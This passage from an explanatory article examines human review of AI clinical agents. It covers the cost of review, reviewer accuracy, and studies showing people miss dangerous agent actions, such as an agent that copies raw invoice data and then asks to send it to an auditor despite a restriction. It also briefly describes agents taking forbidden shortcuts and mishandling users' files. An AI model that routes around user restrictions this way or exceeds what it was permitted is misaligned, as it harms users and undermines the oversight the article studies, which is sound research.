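| GLM-5.2 | Did not qualify | Did not qualify | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

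Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at 76%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a clinician. GLM-5.2's rule sent 10.9% of cases for review and reached an estimated 76.2%, but the lower end of the interval around that estimate was 72.5%.

No system could meet a target above 90%, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time and no agent's unreviewed answers were right more often than that. Even at a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, since the five-point margin raised the requirement on the first half to 90%. These targets are low for medical work, as a 76% target allows nearly one answer in four to be wrong.

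### The monthly bill

The study treats every review as equally expensive but doesn't estimate the cost in dollars. Suppose a hospital group audits 10,000 cases a month, and each review takes a clinician 15 minutes at $100 an hour. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the 750 cases, reports that running the agents costs $0.73 a case for GPT-5.4 and $0.92 for Sonnet 5.

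| Per month | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 3,920 | 2,960 |
| Clinicians' time | 980 hours | 740 hours |
| Cost of review | $98,000 | $74,000 |
| Cost of running the agent | $7,300 | $9,200 |
| Total cost | $105,300 | $83,200 |
| Wrong answers after review | 1,720 | 1,440 |
| Wrong answers that nobody reviewed | 1,330 | 1,140 |

Sonnet 5 costs more to run but saves about $22,000 a month overall. It would be cheaper as long as a review costs more than about $2, which pays for just over a minute of the clinician's time. For comparison, reviewing all 10,000 cases would cost $250,000. Actual costs could be higher than those in the table, because the cases an agent is unsure about may take longer than average to review.

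Most of the wrong answers come from cases in which the agent was confident, so hiring better reviewers wouldn't remove them.

### How good the reviewers have to be

No clinician reviewed the agents' answers in this study, so the 90% is an assumption. In the benchmark paper by Chatrath and colleagues, two clinicians independently judged the same 25 cases and agreed on only 80%. In a larger sample, clinicians' verdicts matched the reference verdict in 64 of 70 cases (91%). Three models had produced the reference verdicts, and in the 24 cases where the models split two to one, clinicians matched the reference in only 18 (75%). Reviewers receive the cases the agent flagged as doubtful, which may be more like those 24 split cases.

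Some mismatches may be errors in the reference verdicts. Clinicians decided these verdicts themselves only in the 11 cases where all three models disagreed. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the 16 systems tested, which may inflate their scores.

If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, they must review 41.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's to reach the 76% target. Nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to a clinician.

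A hospital might also set its rule and then discover that its reviewers are less accurate than it assumed. Sonnet 5's original rule would still qualify if reviewers were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's requires about 81%. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, only five of the 16 rules would qualify.

Based on the paper's figures, both agents were right on about 55% of the cases their rules sent to review. If clinicians approved all these answers unread, reliability would fall to what the agents achieve alone, about 75% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's rule would still qualify if clinicians checked just over a third of these cases with 90% accuracy and approved the rest unread, while GPT-5.4's would need them to check nearly three-quarters.

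### How carefully people approve steps

People who approve an agent's individual actions often miss dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users approve without looking. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they seem to examine plans more critically.

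In a more direct, controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had the software replace one request with a clearly dangerous command partway through each coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a good reason to send people fewer requests. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

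Some users stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so a company shouldn't treat it as evidence that people trust the agent.

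People judge an agent's actions better when they can see how each action relates to earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

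| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

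Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from organising the facts could be due to chance. The drop from 55.0% to 32.5% is stronger evidence that reviewers need the restrictions and the earlier steps.

Suppose the refund shop had staff review all 1,000 of its daily payments, 100 of them faulty, and they did as well as the best group in the experiment. The reviews would take about nine hours at 33 seconds each. Staff would approve 24 faulty payments and refuse nearly 130 sound ones. They would probably do worse in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and people tend to be less alert when faults are rare.

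Reviewing a whole run takes longer and isn't much more dependable. In a small study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviews took about five to ten minutes on average, depending on the display and on whether the answer was right. The displays were used with different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

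Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can make a wrong answer more convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around the requirements and assumptions. Another group found errors faster with its help, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

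Reviewers can also seem busy without reviewing carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some than on others.

A company can measure how often its reviewers are right instead of assuming 90%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also suggests planting wrong proposals and having software block them before they take effect. If the hospital planted enough realistic errors among the agent's doubtful cases, it could estimate what share of them its clinicians catch and use that figure when setting the review rule.

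### Whether step scores would reduce the review

The 39.2% and 29.6% figures come from rules that use only the agent's confidence in its final answer. Chatrath and colleagues didn't test using step scores to choose cases for review. They did test a stricter definition of success, which also required a run to be free of serious process faults. GPT-5.5 judged the runs against lists of shortcuts that clinicians had forbidden, and 21.9% of all runs contained at least one forbidden shortcut.

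Under this stricter definition, the share of cases clinicians would have to review at the 76% target rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4. The paper's text describes both systems as undeployable under this definition, but its table shows that both qualify for deployment. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, clinicians would have to review every case.

The same fault labels could also help decide which cases to review. The figures in the two papers imply that, averaged across the 16 systems, runs with a fault reached the right verdict about 44% of the time, compared with 78% for runs without one. If clinicians reviewed only the runs with a fault, they would see 22% of cases, and if they were right 90% of the time, average reliability would be about 81%. Rules based on stated confidence required reviewing an average of 33% of cases to reach at least 80% reliability on the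 second half.

This difference is promising but rough. It arises partly because systems that state few confidence values can't reach 80% without overshooting. For Kimi K2.7 Code, the two methods need almost the same amount of review, about 30%. GPT-5.5 also helped produce the reference verdicts, so any mistakes it repeated as the judge would make the fault labels look more informative than they are.

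One case shows what the labels can add. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the record contained no test of the fluid for infection, so the right verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems answered yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them claimed there was no infection despite the missing test, which the judge marked as a fault. Reviewing the marked runs would have caught those seven wrong answers without flagging any of the three right ones, but it would have missed the other six wrong answers. A stricter rule could send a run to review whenever the agent failed to confirm that doctors had investigated the likely causes. That rule would have flagged all 16 runs, because no system confirmed this.

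To find out whether step scores reduce the amount of review needed, researchers could run one agent on one set of cases and compare four ways of choosing which to review: at random, by stated confidence, by step scores, and by confidence and step scores together. They would set each rule using some cases, then apply it unchanged to the rest and compare the cost of reaching the same reliability. Clinicians would have to do the reviews and record their time. The cost should include running the step judge, which should be a different model from any that produced the reference verdicts. Step scores would be worth using if adding them to stated confidence lowered the total cost.

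The comparison would need more than 375 test cases, because with 375, Sonnet 5's reliability can be measured only to within about three percentage points either way. Raising its target from 76% to 80% took another 12 percentage points of review, so a three-point error could easily hide a real saving in review or suggest one that doesn't exist.

Testing step checks during a run needs a different experiment from READY's, in which review came after the agent had finished and Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved runs. If a clinician corrects the patient's normal creatinine level halfway through, everything the agent does afterwards may change, and a saved run can't show how. They note that researchers would have to execute or simulate each rule for stepping in mid-run, and they leave large-scale tests to future work. A hospital could randomly assign new cases to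 two groups, with clinicians reviewing doubtful answers at the end in one and stepping in at flagged steps in the other. It could then compare the clinicians' time and the number of wrong verdicts.
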